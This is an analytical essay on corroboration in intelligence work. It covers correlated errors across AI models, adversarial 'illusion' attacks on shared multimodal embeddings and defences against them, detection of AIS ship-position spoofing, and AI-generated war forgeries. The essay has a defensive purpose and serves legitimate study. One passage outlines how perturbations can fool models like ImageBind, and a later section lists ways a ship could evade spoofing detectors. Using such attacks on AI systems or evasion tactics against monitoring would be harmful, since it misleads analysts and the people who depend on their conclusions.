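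Developers can extend this reuse to different kinds of data through a common embedding space. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) explains how ImageBind, a widely studied model, does this with a separate encoder for each kind of input. Training adjusts the encoders until matching inputs, such as a picture of a dog and the sound of barking, produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A tool can then label a photograph by finding the word whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

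Similarly, a developer could train a radar encoder to match an optical one, using paired images of the same places. The radar encoder might then inherit the optical encoder's blind spots. If the optical encoder gives launchers and fuel trucks nearly the same numbers, training pushes the radar encoder to do the same, even though the two may look different in the radar images. This is an inference from the training method, and measuring the strength of the effect would require tests on a particular model.

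*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows that an attacker can exploit a common embedding space by making small changes to an input until its numbers match those of something else he has chosen, such as a sound or a piece of text. A person looking at an altered picture still sees the original, but every tool that works from the altered numbers, including tools the attacker doesn't know about, receives his version. In tests on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a similar model, more than 99 percent of attacks on classification succeeded. The attacks also misled software for generating images and text and for retrieving sounds.

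An attack of this kind corrupts the output of every tool that reads the altered input, but it leaves the other inputs unchanged. If an adversary alters an optical image, an object detector, a captioning program and an image search may all misidentify a vehicle as a fuel truck. The three tools agree, but they all rely on the same channel. An unaltered radar image of the same vehicle would still provide accurate measurements, so comparing the two channels could expose the deception.

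Most of the evidence about intelligence systems in particular is by analogy with other systems. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources for military staff. The platform can run models from several developers, so those models don't necessarily share a backbone. But models from different developers may also start from the same public backbone, so counting suppliers can't establish how many separate models an agency has.

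### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An agency could avoid a shared backbone by commissioning separate models. Safety engineers applied the same idea to ordinary software in N-version programming, where several teams write programs from one specification and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with a problem close to intelligence work. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar reflections to determine whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss their programs with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million randomly generated cases.

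Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed at once. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. One test was whether three points lay on a straight line, which some programmers checked by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but rounding makes this assumption false in borderline cases.

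Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and several faults in the most experienced real-time programmer's code also appeared in other programmers' code. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so competent people go wrong in the same places. If so, separating the teams doesn't remove the shared cause, because it lies in the task.

The published counts also give a rough idea of how much voting still helps. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million cases. Among three programs picked at random, at least two would fail together about 37 times in a million, compared with about once if failures were independent. Voting would therefore have removed roughly 95 percent of failures, while an engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to remove nearly all of them.

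The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Interest in the method has revived because language models can now write many versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But versions from one language model share an additional source of error, the model itself.

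### Different language models, the same wrong answer

Using models from different companies may not restore independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

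Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, since strong models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. The figures show that the models' errors coincide, but not that shared training data is the cause.

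Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the answers of others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. An agency that uses a second model to check a first model's reading of an intercepted message could overestimate that reading's accuracy for the same reason.

Forecasts show a similar effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

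If three forecasters' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, averaging the forecasts leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of that variance. Averaging would remove two-thirds of the variance for independent forecasters, about half for human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, and only 15 percent for the three models. The comparison with people is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model.

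A majority vote can do worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The best one answered 90.5 percent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. The best model's score is a somewhat generous comparison because the model was chosen after the results were known, and an agency would have to choose in advance.

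In all of these tests, the models received identical questions. Separate intelligence channels give models different evidence, such as a radar image for one and a transcript for another, so the models' errors should have less in common. The results apply more directly when an agency gives several models the same document and treats their agreement as corroboration, even though they are all reading a single channel.

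Image models from different developers can have common weaknesses as well, which is what lets the attacks in *GeoThreat* transfer between them.

### When one shared model might be safer

A shared backbone also lets an agency test one model instead of many and correct a fault once for every tool. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a repair for ImageBind. A generative model reconstructs the suspicious input several times, which tends to remove the attacker's small changes, and the system combines the results. This cut the success rate of illusion attacks to near zero and did not depend on which task came next.

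The result partly addresses the concern raised by the attacks on embeddings, but reconstruction only removes changes to the data. A decoy in the scene looks the same in the original image and in a faithful reconstruction. An attacker who knows about the defence may also look for changes that reconstruction doesn't remove.

*REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of the robustness of shared models for overhead imagery. Earlier work covered models built for single tasks. *REOBench* deals with civil earth observation, so an intelligence agency would still have to repeat the tests with its own sensors and targets.

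In the earlier arithmetic, three tools with separate backbones, each fooled 10 percent of the time and with a fifth of their failures shared, all fail together about 2 percent of the time. If the tools shared one backbone and its failures always affected all three, extra testing and repair would have to cut its failure rate from 10 to 2 percent to match that. Such an improvement is plausible for accidental errors. The average failure rate matters less against a deceiver, because he can search a single backbone for inputs that fool it and use them repeatedly against all three tools.

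An agency can compare the two designs by running both on vehicles whose identity it knows, including its own decoys, and counting how often all the channels misidentify the same vehicle. Among 500 vehicles that are not launchers, three independent channels that each have a 10 percent error rate would typically all misidentify at most one. If all three channels shared a fifth of their errors, they would all misidentify about ten. The agency can count shared errors without knowing their cause, but it will find only those that its test vehicles trigger.

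## What cross-checking ship positions shows

Tests on vehicles reveal only the errors shared between sensors that the testers managed to cause. At sea, governments and smugglers practice real deception, and much of the data that could reveal it is public or for sale. Ship tracking is therefore the best public test of cross-checking, though nobody has a list of correct answers to check the results against.

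International rules require ships above 300 gross tons, and all passenger ships, to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The AIS transponder gets the position from a receiver that uses GPS or another satellite navigation system (GNSS) and calculates the position from the arrival times of satellite signals. These signals are faint when they reach the ship, and the civilian ones usually have no encryption or proof of origin. A stronger counterfeit signal can therefore make the receiver calculate a false position, which the transponder then broadcasts.

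### Three kinds of false track

Spoofing by outsiders shifts the reported positions of many ships at once, usually without their crews' involvement. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). The tracking company MarineTraffic noted that the tracks didn't match the ships' reported headings. A large ship's heading normally comes from a compass, not GNSS, so even a single AIS message can contain a small cross-check.

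A ship can also falsify its own broadcast while its receiver works correctly. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes the tanker Hyperion, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. The ship reported positions on land around its port calls near Vladivostok, while other ships in the same corridor reported normally. People in the port could see the ship, so the false positions could only mislead distant observers such as regulators and commodity traders. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

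A track can be invented for a ship that doesn't exist. On 22 November 2026 a very large Iranian tanker named Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some tracking platforms, apparently leaving the Persian Gulf. By the next day it seemed to have passed the American naval blockade. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), the tanker had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life, and no record of any earlier voyage. Several other tracking services didn't show it. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist. Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) reported that one tracking site called the tanker fake on the day it appeared.

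Checking records quickly exposed the Khat Shekan because whoever invented the ship gave it no history. Before the war, some tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil had taken the identities of demolished ships, each of which came with a genuine identification number and years of real voyages.

### Finding interference in the ships' own reports

Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to detect outside spoofing worldwide using AIS alone. Their main data came from Spire Global, which collects AIS broadcasts by satellite, and covered late November 2024 to early February 2025. They analysed more than 367,000 vessels.

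Their software first predicts each ship's movement with a Kalman filter, the same kind of running estimate that Shen and colleagues attacked in Baidu's car. It assumes that a ship keeps its speed and heading until its next report. If more than seven minutes pass without a report, the software restarts the prediction.

The software then flags any report that

- puts the ship on land, with a margin of 1 kilometre along the coast;
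- lies more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position; or
- implies a speed above 60 knots.

These limits are generous. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 1.4 kilometres in three minutes, so even an instant U-turn would put it only 2.8 kilometres from its predicted position. Large merchant ships rarely exceed 30 knots, and fast patrol boats reach about 45.

A single flag is weak evidence of deception, because 36.1 percent of the vessels had at least one report more than 5 kilometres from its predicted position before any filtering. The software therefore records an episode only when at least 70 percent of a ship's data points in a 30-minute window are flagged, and ends it only after two hours without a flag. This left 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7 percent of the total.

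The last stage compares ships with one another. For each episode, the software draws a line between the last normal position before it and the first normal position after it. Where the lines of different ships cross, something may have displaced them together. The software looks for at least five crossings within a radius of 50 kilometres, a distance based on how far a transmitter can reach. Radio of this kind travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits its range to

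d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and the ship's antenna in metres. Realistic heights for a transmitter on the ground give ranges between 26 and 64 kilometres. This stage excludes anomalies that affect only one ship, which are treated as faults or as broadcasts falsified by the ship itself.

Of the resulting 31 hotspots, Raymaker and colleagues graded 13 as corroborated because outside reports or known conflicts supported them. They graded nine more as newly identified spoofing, which had a distinctive pattern but no outside report. The other nine had weaker evidence. The first two groups make up the "at least 22" hotspots with strong evidence. The team did the grading itself and knew which zone it was looking at.

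The locations don't depend much on the team's distance limit, since any limit from 2 to 10 kilometres produced the same 31 hotspots. The persistence rule matters more. Requiring 90 percent of data points to be flagged, instead of 70, would have removed 14 of them. The team also ran the software on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of vessels at each port, and most of those had faulty transmitters or shared an identity number with another ship.

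One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Port Sudan. On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier Charmous suddenly appeared to move in a straight line away from the coast, and at least 11 nearby ships appeared to shift the same way at the same time. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported track jumped onto a false straight line, and salvagers needed more than five weeks to free it. The January and May tracks followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre.

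A match that close is strong evidence that a single source operated in both months. Data that could have been used to warn the crew therefore existed before the grounding. But Raymaker and colleagues found the pattern afterwards, when they already knew which part of the Red Sea mattered. A live service would have had to persuade crews to take 31 such zones seriously.

### When agreement is the warning

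In the search for missile launchers, agreement among three channels made a conclusion more credible, but in these data, agreement among many ships reveals the deception. On 11 May 2026, about 120 vessels reported that they were in a circle roughly an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, moving at nearly 50 knots but making no progress, according to Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate*. Their reported speed was below Raymaker and colleagues' limit, but their reported position was impossible because it was on land. A rule that trusted the majority of ships would have accepted that position.

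The 120 reports amount to one channel, because every receiver was processing the same false signal. Ordinary receiver faults occur on different ships at different times and shift their reported positions in different directions, so when the positions of dozens of ships jump together, a shared cause is a much better explanation than independent faults.

The shared cause could in theory be captains working together. To test this, Raymaker and colleagues counted flags and ship types. The median hotspot contained ships from 30 flag states and five classes, and 72 percent of them followed the same pattern of displacement, which few smugglers could organise across such a varied group.

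Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, applied an even stricter test of agreement to AIS data from December 2025 to February 2026. Their software requires the reported positions of at least two ships to jump from the same area, about 10 kilometres in radius, to almost the same point, within about 10 metres. It found repeated events near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, the Black Sea ports and Haifa. Ships in Haifa's harbour falsely appeared near Queen Alia airport in Jordan, where Raymaker and colleagues, using different data, had seen the positions of ships off Gaza and Israel converge a year earlier.

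How a circular track should be interpreted depends heavily on whether several ships share the error. Near Kaliningrad, Winkel and colleagues found smooth, regular circles that several ships occupied in turn. Off Haifa they found rougher circles, each made by a single ship, and judged that those ships were probably manoeuvring or fishing.

### What else makes a ship jump

Winkel and colleagues' software also raised alarms around Amsterdam every day. Some ships there appeared to jump briefly to Africa, and others back to the port they had left. The team thinks these are data errors, but the same error passes the two-ship test if it affects several ships from one area. Agreement between ships shows that the reports have a common cause, which may be a fault in the network that collects them.

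*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) measured how common such faults are in about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 vessels in South Korean waters. The messages were from November and December 2024, when the South Korean military announced GPS jamming.

| What the analysis found | Share of vessels |
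|---|---|
| Old position rebroadcast with a new time stamp | 33.9% |
| Movement that seemed physically impossible | 14.0% |
| Unusually long gap between reports | 65.2% |
| Part of a multi-ship event consistent with spoofing | 0.36% |
| Part of a multi-ship event consistent with jamming | 0.91% |

The team removed rebroadcast messages before testing for impossible movement. 5,242 vessels still appeared to move impossibly, but only 134 of them were part of the 48 events consistent with spoofing. One ship had scattered false positions on all 47 days it reported, while its neighbours reported normally, so the most likely reason is a faulty sensor.

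None of these studies can give a true error rate, because no one has confirmed which events were spoofing. The studies also sometimes contradict one another. Park and colleagues' example of spoofing is an event in which two ships' positions repeatedly jumped by about 200 metres. Raymaker and colleagues attribute errors of that size to harmless causes, such as signals reflecting off nearby surfaces, and their software ignores them.

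A larger disagreement concerns the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships appeared to jump due north, south, east or west on 31 December 2024, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues count this among their nine newly identified spoofing zones. Winkel and colleagues discard jumps along a single axis, because an error in transmitting or decoding one coordinate would produce them.

The second explanation fits the geometry better. A counterfeit signal usually gives all receivers the same false position or track, so it's hard to see why each ship would keep its own latitude or longitude. But random errors shouldn't affect almost 200 ships at once, and Raymaker and colleagues found the same jumps in a public American government feed. More AIS data is unlikely to show which explanation is right, since AIS records only the position each ship reported, not the signals its receiver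 picked up.

### Checks that use different physics

Satellites can look for the ship itself. In SAR images, a steel ship usually shows up as a bright spot because its sides reflect the radar pulse back to the satellite, while a calm sea reflects most of it away. Optical images show more about the type of ship but, unlike radar, need daylight and clear skies.

Satellites can also locate a ship by its radio emissions, including its AIS broadcast, its navigation radar and its satellite phone. Two satellites some distance apart receive the same pulse at slightly different times. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a difference of 100 microseconds means the ship is 30 kilometres closer to one satellite than to the other. This places it on a curve along the sea's surface. A third satellite gives another curve, and the ship is where they cross. The method locates the transmitter regardless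 of the position reported in the AIS message.

These checks give different results for the three kinds of false track.

| Kind of false track | Image of the reported position | Where the AIS signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outside spoofing | No ship, or an unrelated one | The real ship |
| Ship falsifying its own position | No ship, or an unrelated one | The real ship |
| Invented ship | No ship, or an unrelated one | A transmitter elsewhere, or no radio signal if someone entered the data online |

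Neither check separates outside spoofing from a self-falsified position. For that, the analyst still has to see whether nearby ships were displaced too.

To match a radar image to AIS reports, the software finds the bright spots in the image and estimates each ship's length. It then estimates where every reporting ship was when the satellite took the image, usually by interpolating between the reports before and after. Finally, it pairs each spot with the nearest ship of a suitable length within a maximum distance.

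Satellite radar shows moving ships slightly out of place. It uses small frequency shifts to determine position along the satellite's path, and a ship's own motion also shifts the frequency. The displacement is roughly the ship's speed toward or away from the radar, multiplied by the distance to the satellite and divided by the satellite's speed. A ship approaching at 5 metres per second, 850 kilometres from a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second, would appear about 570 metres from its true position. The software has to correct for this error or allow for it.

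Gaps between AIS reports matter more. If a ship travelling at 15 knots last reported its position ten minutes before the image, it can be anywhere within 4.6 kilometres of that position, an area of about 67 square kilometres. After an hour without a report, the area is about 2,400 square kilometres. In a busy strait, an area that size could contain many ships of similar length, and the software may match a false AIS position to an unrelated ship, making the position appear confirmed.

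Cross-checking can also make honest ships look deceptive, because each sensor misses some ships. The shore stations that Winkel and colleagues used typically receive AIS signals from up to about 200 kilometres away, so an honest ship farther out may appear on the radar image with no matching AIS report. Small or wooden vessels can broadcast correctly but be too faint for the radar to detect.

### Two tankers and a satellite

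For days the tanker Niba reported the same position off Dubai, but satellite images showed no ship there. Nine days later it reappeared as the Banian, under the flag of Angola instead of Palau, on its way to a Chinese port. Watson's *Wie Irans Schattenflotte die US-Blockade in der Strasse von Hormus umgeht*, a Swiss news article, describes the case in its summary of an analysis by the German magazine Der Spiegel of ship data from the Gulf between 25 February and 6 May 2026. On AIS alone, the Niba would look like a ship at anchor off Dubai, and none of Raymaker and colleagues' three movement tests would flag it.

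The empty image shows that the position was false, but not who falsified it. GNSS interference was widespread in the Gulf that spring, and some spoofing makes receivers report a fixed position. The tanker's new name and flag make concealment much more likely, but that evidence comes from AIS and registration data, not from the image. The image also doesn't show where the tanker was in the meantime. To find out, an analyst would need another image that happened to include the tanker and a way to recognise it.

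The Caroline Bezengi, a sanctioned tanker carrying Russian oil, was hard to identify. It sent its last AIS signal off Yemen on 11 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sanctioned tanker is leaking oil near Oman* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Shadow Fleet Tanker Appears to Spill Oil off Coast of Oman* (2026) reports that satellite images showed a large ship motionless beside a small Omani island from at least 23 June to 18 July, with an oil slick around it. The ship was roughly 280 metres long and 50 to 60 metres wide, which fits the missing tanker.

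The last signal came twelve days before the earliest of those dates. At 10 knots a ship can travel more than 5,000 kilometres in that time, so the last reported position hardly narrows the search. The ship's size is also weak evidence, because tankers of this class have similar dimensions. The identification is still convincing because other evidence supports it. The crew had reported a suspected bomb attack off southern Oman on 8 June, and Reuters obtained video that appears to show the tanker at the island.

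### Why most alarms would be false

If a service compared every AIS report with radar images, most of its alarms could be false because deception is rare. Suppose 1 observation in 10,000 is deceptive, the check catches 95 percent of those, and 5 percent of honest observations also fail to match. In a million observations, the check would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 0.2 percent of the 50,090 alarms would be real.

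The check is informative despite the low figure. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19 (95/5), so it raises the probability of deception from 0.01 to 0.19 percent. But an analyst who investigated every alarm would look into more than 500 innocent ships for each guilty one.

| Deceptive observations | Honest observations that mismatch | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
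| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 in 15 | 5% | 58% |
| 1 in 15 | 30% | 18% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the check caught every deception, the first figure would still be 0.2 percent. Reducing innocent mismatches helps far more, and so does running the check where deception is common.

The assumed 5 percent may be too high or too low, depending on what counts as an observation. Park and colleagues found unusually long reporting gaps for 65 percent of vessels over two months, but for only about 0.6 percent of position reports. A service that flags every ship that has ever had such a gap will flag most of the fleet. Only 340 of the 24,420 vessels with gaps, or 1.4 percent, were part of an event consistent with jamming. These figures measure gaps in AIS reporting, not failed radar matches, but a ship with a gap when the satellite passes will produce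 a failed match.

The last two rows of the table resemble conditions in a war zone. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* reports that 231 of 3,396 vessels near the strait in March 2026, about one in 15, had suspicious position data. The company sells ship monitoring. Its count also includes ships whose reported positions were shifted by outside interference, so the share of ships practising deception was probably much lower.

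Innocent mismatches also become more common in a war. Rigzone reports that captains were switching off their transponders so that hostile forces couldn't target them. A radar match can show that a ship was silent but not why. *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) argues from a ship captain's point of view that a silent tanker remains visible to radar and satellites, and that what matters is whether the captain can later prove the silence was for security and not concealment.

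Requiring a second check to agree can reduce false alarms. If the second check had the same error rates as the first, about 90 deceptions and 2,500 honest observations among the million would still be flagged, so 3.5 percent of alarms would be real. Requiring a third would raise that share to about 41 percent, but 14 of the 100 deceptions would be missed. As with the launcher flags, this holds only if the errors are independent. Two checks that both depend on AIS reception would fail together whenever a ship sailed out of range.

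Raymaker and colleagues' persistence rule applies the same idea without a new sensor, and it cut the suspects from 36.1 percent of vessels to 0.7 percent. An agency can also focus on a group of ships in which deception is far more common than 1 in 10,000, such as sanctioned tankers approaching an oil terminal. An alarm about one of those ships deserves more attention than an alarm in the general traffic.

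### What a deceiver could still do

A ship that falsifies its own position can evade the movement tests by slowly moving the false track away from the true one. If the false track runs 1 knot faster than the ship, it will be 18.5 kilometres ahead after ten hours without any jumps. The Kalman filter follows it because every report lies close to the last prediction. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses interference that stays within plausible limits, and describe their results as a lower bound. This would be harder for outside spoofers, because ships in different places would need different false starting positions.

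A ship's crew can also time the deception. Many imaging satellites follow predictable orbits, so the ship can return to its reported position before a pass, or falsify its track only while it is loading. Radio-locating satellites and commercial images taken at short notice make this riskier, because the crew can't foresee every pass.

A second ship could defeat the image check. A tanker on its way to load sanctioned oil could go silent while another of the same size waited offshore and broadcast the first tanker's identity. Radar would find a ship of the right length at the reported position, and radio location would confirm that the signal came from there. Both measurements would be accurate, but the ship would be misidentified. The second tanker is Jones's decoy that costs as much as a real ship, though a smuggler with several tankers may already own one. The analyst's best chance of detecting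 the swap would be to notice the silent tanker at the terminal or obtain an image sharp enough to tell the two apart.

A smuggler can most easily hide a false position amid interference that someone else is causing. Raymaker and colleagues' method treats a ship's anomaly as externally caused if it coincides with other ships' anomalies in a persistent hotspot. A smuggler who falsified his position inside such a hotspot, in a similar way and at the same time as the spoofing, would look like one of its victims. Interference was common near Hormuz in March 2026, when maritime authorities counted more than 600 GNSS disruptions in 24 hours.

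## Whether generative AI makes consistent forgeries cheap

Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or sound on request, could have given the invented tanker Khat Shekan the history it lacked, including registration papers, shipyard photographs and posts by the crew. A single false picture now costs almost nothing to make. The value of corroboration depends on whether it has also become cheap to make a picture, post, document, voice recording and data feed that agree on place, time and detail.

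Generative AI helps a forger most when he publishes material for an open-source collection system to pick up. It helps less when he inserts material into a feed that the analyst already trusts, such as a photo agency's database, and least when he tries to produce physical signals that the other side's own sensors will record.

### Forgeries in the Iran war

Many forgeries appeared during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. The best known came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. It posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, identified the site as an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025.

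AFP's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that a row of cars gave away a forged image of destruction, because they stood in the same positions in an old Google Earth image. Some buildings had also changed shape.

Iran had attacked the base, and real satellite images showed damage, but not the damage shown in the forged image. A system that checked only whether the base had been hit could therefore have treated the forgery as confirmed. The forgery was still worthless as evidence, because its maker could have produced the same image even if every drone had missed.

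A second AI-made picture appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft outline painted on the ground in Iran. The coordinates printed on the picture were gibberish. AFP also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make.

Other forgers posed as the open-source analysts who check such pictures. One account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, and posted a picture of a Qatari refinery with several plumes of smoke. DW noticed that the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied them. The real company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and had already disowned all X accounts in its name. A double agent has to earn a good record before lying, but this account used the company's. Software that scores sources by name might have rated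 it as reliable as the real company.

During a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, pictures circulated that seemed to show the main terminal on fire. Satellite images from the company Vantor, formerly Maxar, helped to confirm that the pictures were fake.

| Forgery | What exposed it | What the check required |
|---|---|---|
| Radar "in Qatar" | Cars in identical positions, altered buildings | An older picture of the same place |
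| Bombed aircraft outline | Meaningless coordinates, hidden watermark | Only the forged picture |
| False MizarVision account | Copied smoke, the company's own statement | The forged picture and the real company |
| Burning terminal in Niamey | Vantor's satellite images | A new picture of the same place |

A more careful forger could move the cars, correct the coordinates and use software that adds no watermark. A new picture of the terminal would have exposed even a flawless forgery.

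### More than a hundred fakes in two weeks

The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That is about eight a day, which is good evidence that individual forgeries are easy to make.

The fakes are much weaker evidence about consistent forgeries than about individual ones, because they showed explosions in Tel Aviv, soldiers protesting and other scenes that didn't have to fit together. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most such fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda, but fakes can share a message without agreeing on times and places. Many posters may have had no plan at all and posted for money. Brookings, an American research institute, points out that X pays users according to how many people see their posts.

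One group of fakes came closer to being coordinated. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, and AI-made pictures of the ship in flames then spread on social media. The pictures matched the claim, although nobody has shown that the same people produced both. The United States said the ship was undamaged.

Combining media can also create mismatches between them. The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, and that his lips didn't always match the words.

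Like the list of known wartime deceptions, the Times's count leaves out any forgery that nobody recognised.

### The missing satellite pictures

New pictures of the region became scarce just as the forgeries spread. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, restricted its pictures. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day delay on new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding pictures from 8 March onward, with case-by-case exceptions.

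The satellite company Vantor also restricted access. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Vantor has never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. Reporters therefore had the least access to new pictures of the bases that Iranian media claimed to show in ruins.

Both companies said in March that no government had ordered the limits, which they introduced to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that in April Planet told customers the American government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures indefinitely. Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

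The American government is these companies' largest customer, and its requests influence all of them. Government pressure is therefore a possible common-mode failure, though an analyst might count the companies as separate channels because they own different satellites. Comparing their cameras would not reveal this problem. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites a former American official who said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the limits hindered journalists more than they hindered Iran.

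A delay matters because many forgeries need to work only briefly. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks count most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. A picture that arrives on the fifteenth day is too late to counter a forgery meant to influence a decision on the second day.

DW argues that fabricated pictures filled the gap left by the real ones. This is plausible, but the Times's count can't confirm it, because Planet's first delay began about a week into the war, and some of the 110 fakes probably appeared while new pictures were still available.

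Reporters could still check images against older and coarser pictures. Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites that the United States and its partners used. Washington Post reporters compared them with earlier Planet pictures and with images from Copernicus, the European Union's public satellite programme. Although Iran had an obvious motive to lie, its images appeared to be genuine. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, including ten structures that Iran's images didn't show.

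Copernicus images can't replace commercial ones for every purpose. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that careful analysis of Copernicus images sometimes yields equivalent information. But each pixel in the sharpest Copernicus optical images covers a square of ground 10 metres wide, about twice the length of a car, so they can show that a large building has gone but not whether a row of cars has moved.

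SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. In November, Militarnyi described access as only partly restored.

### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a real place, type a description and get a satellite-style picture of it. The researcher Henk van Ess asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other scenes, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Google withdrew the feature the next day and said it would work on stronger safeguards.

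The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) set out the main objection. Its author had used Google's tool to put a false Russian missile silo beside a real one. He feared that fake pictures would cause panic, help governments dismiss real ones, and damage a tool that independent analysts use as their reference. He didn't expect the fakes to start wars on their own.

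Google replied that the generated pictures carried a watermark. It also said that other users couldn't see them in the main version of Google Earth, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* points out that anyone can still alter a screenshot with another program, so withdrawing the feature made forgery less convenient but didn't prevent it. Any method that starts from a real satellite picture also gives the forger the correct roads, coastline and buildings, so matching the forgery to the real place takes almost no extra work.

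Watermarks are useful mainly when a checker finds one. If 60 percent of forged pictures carry a readable mark and no genuine ones do, a mark proves that a picture is forged. But if an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a picture is forged, finding no mark lowers that chance only to 29 percent. A state that runs its own image generator can leave the mark out, so a missing mark is no evidence against forgery by such a state.

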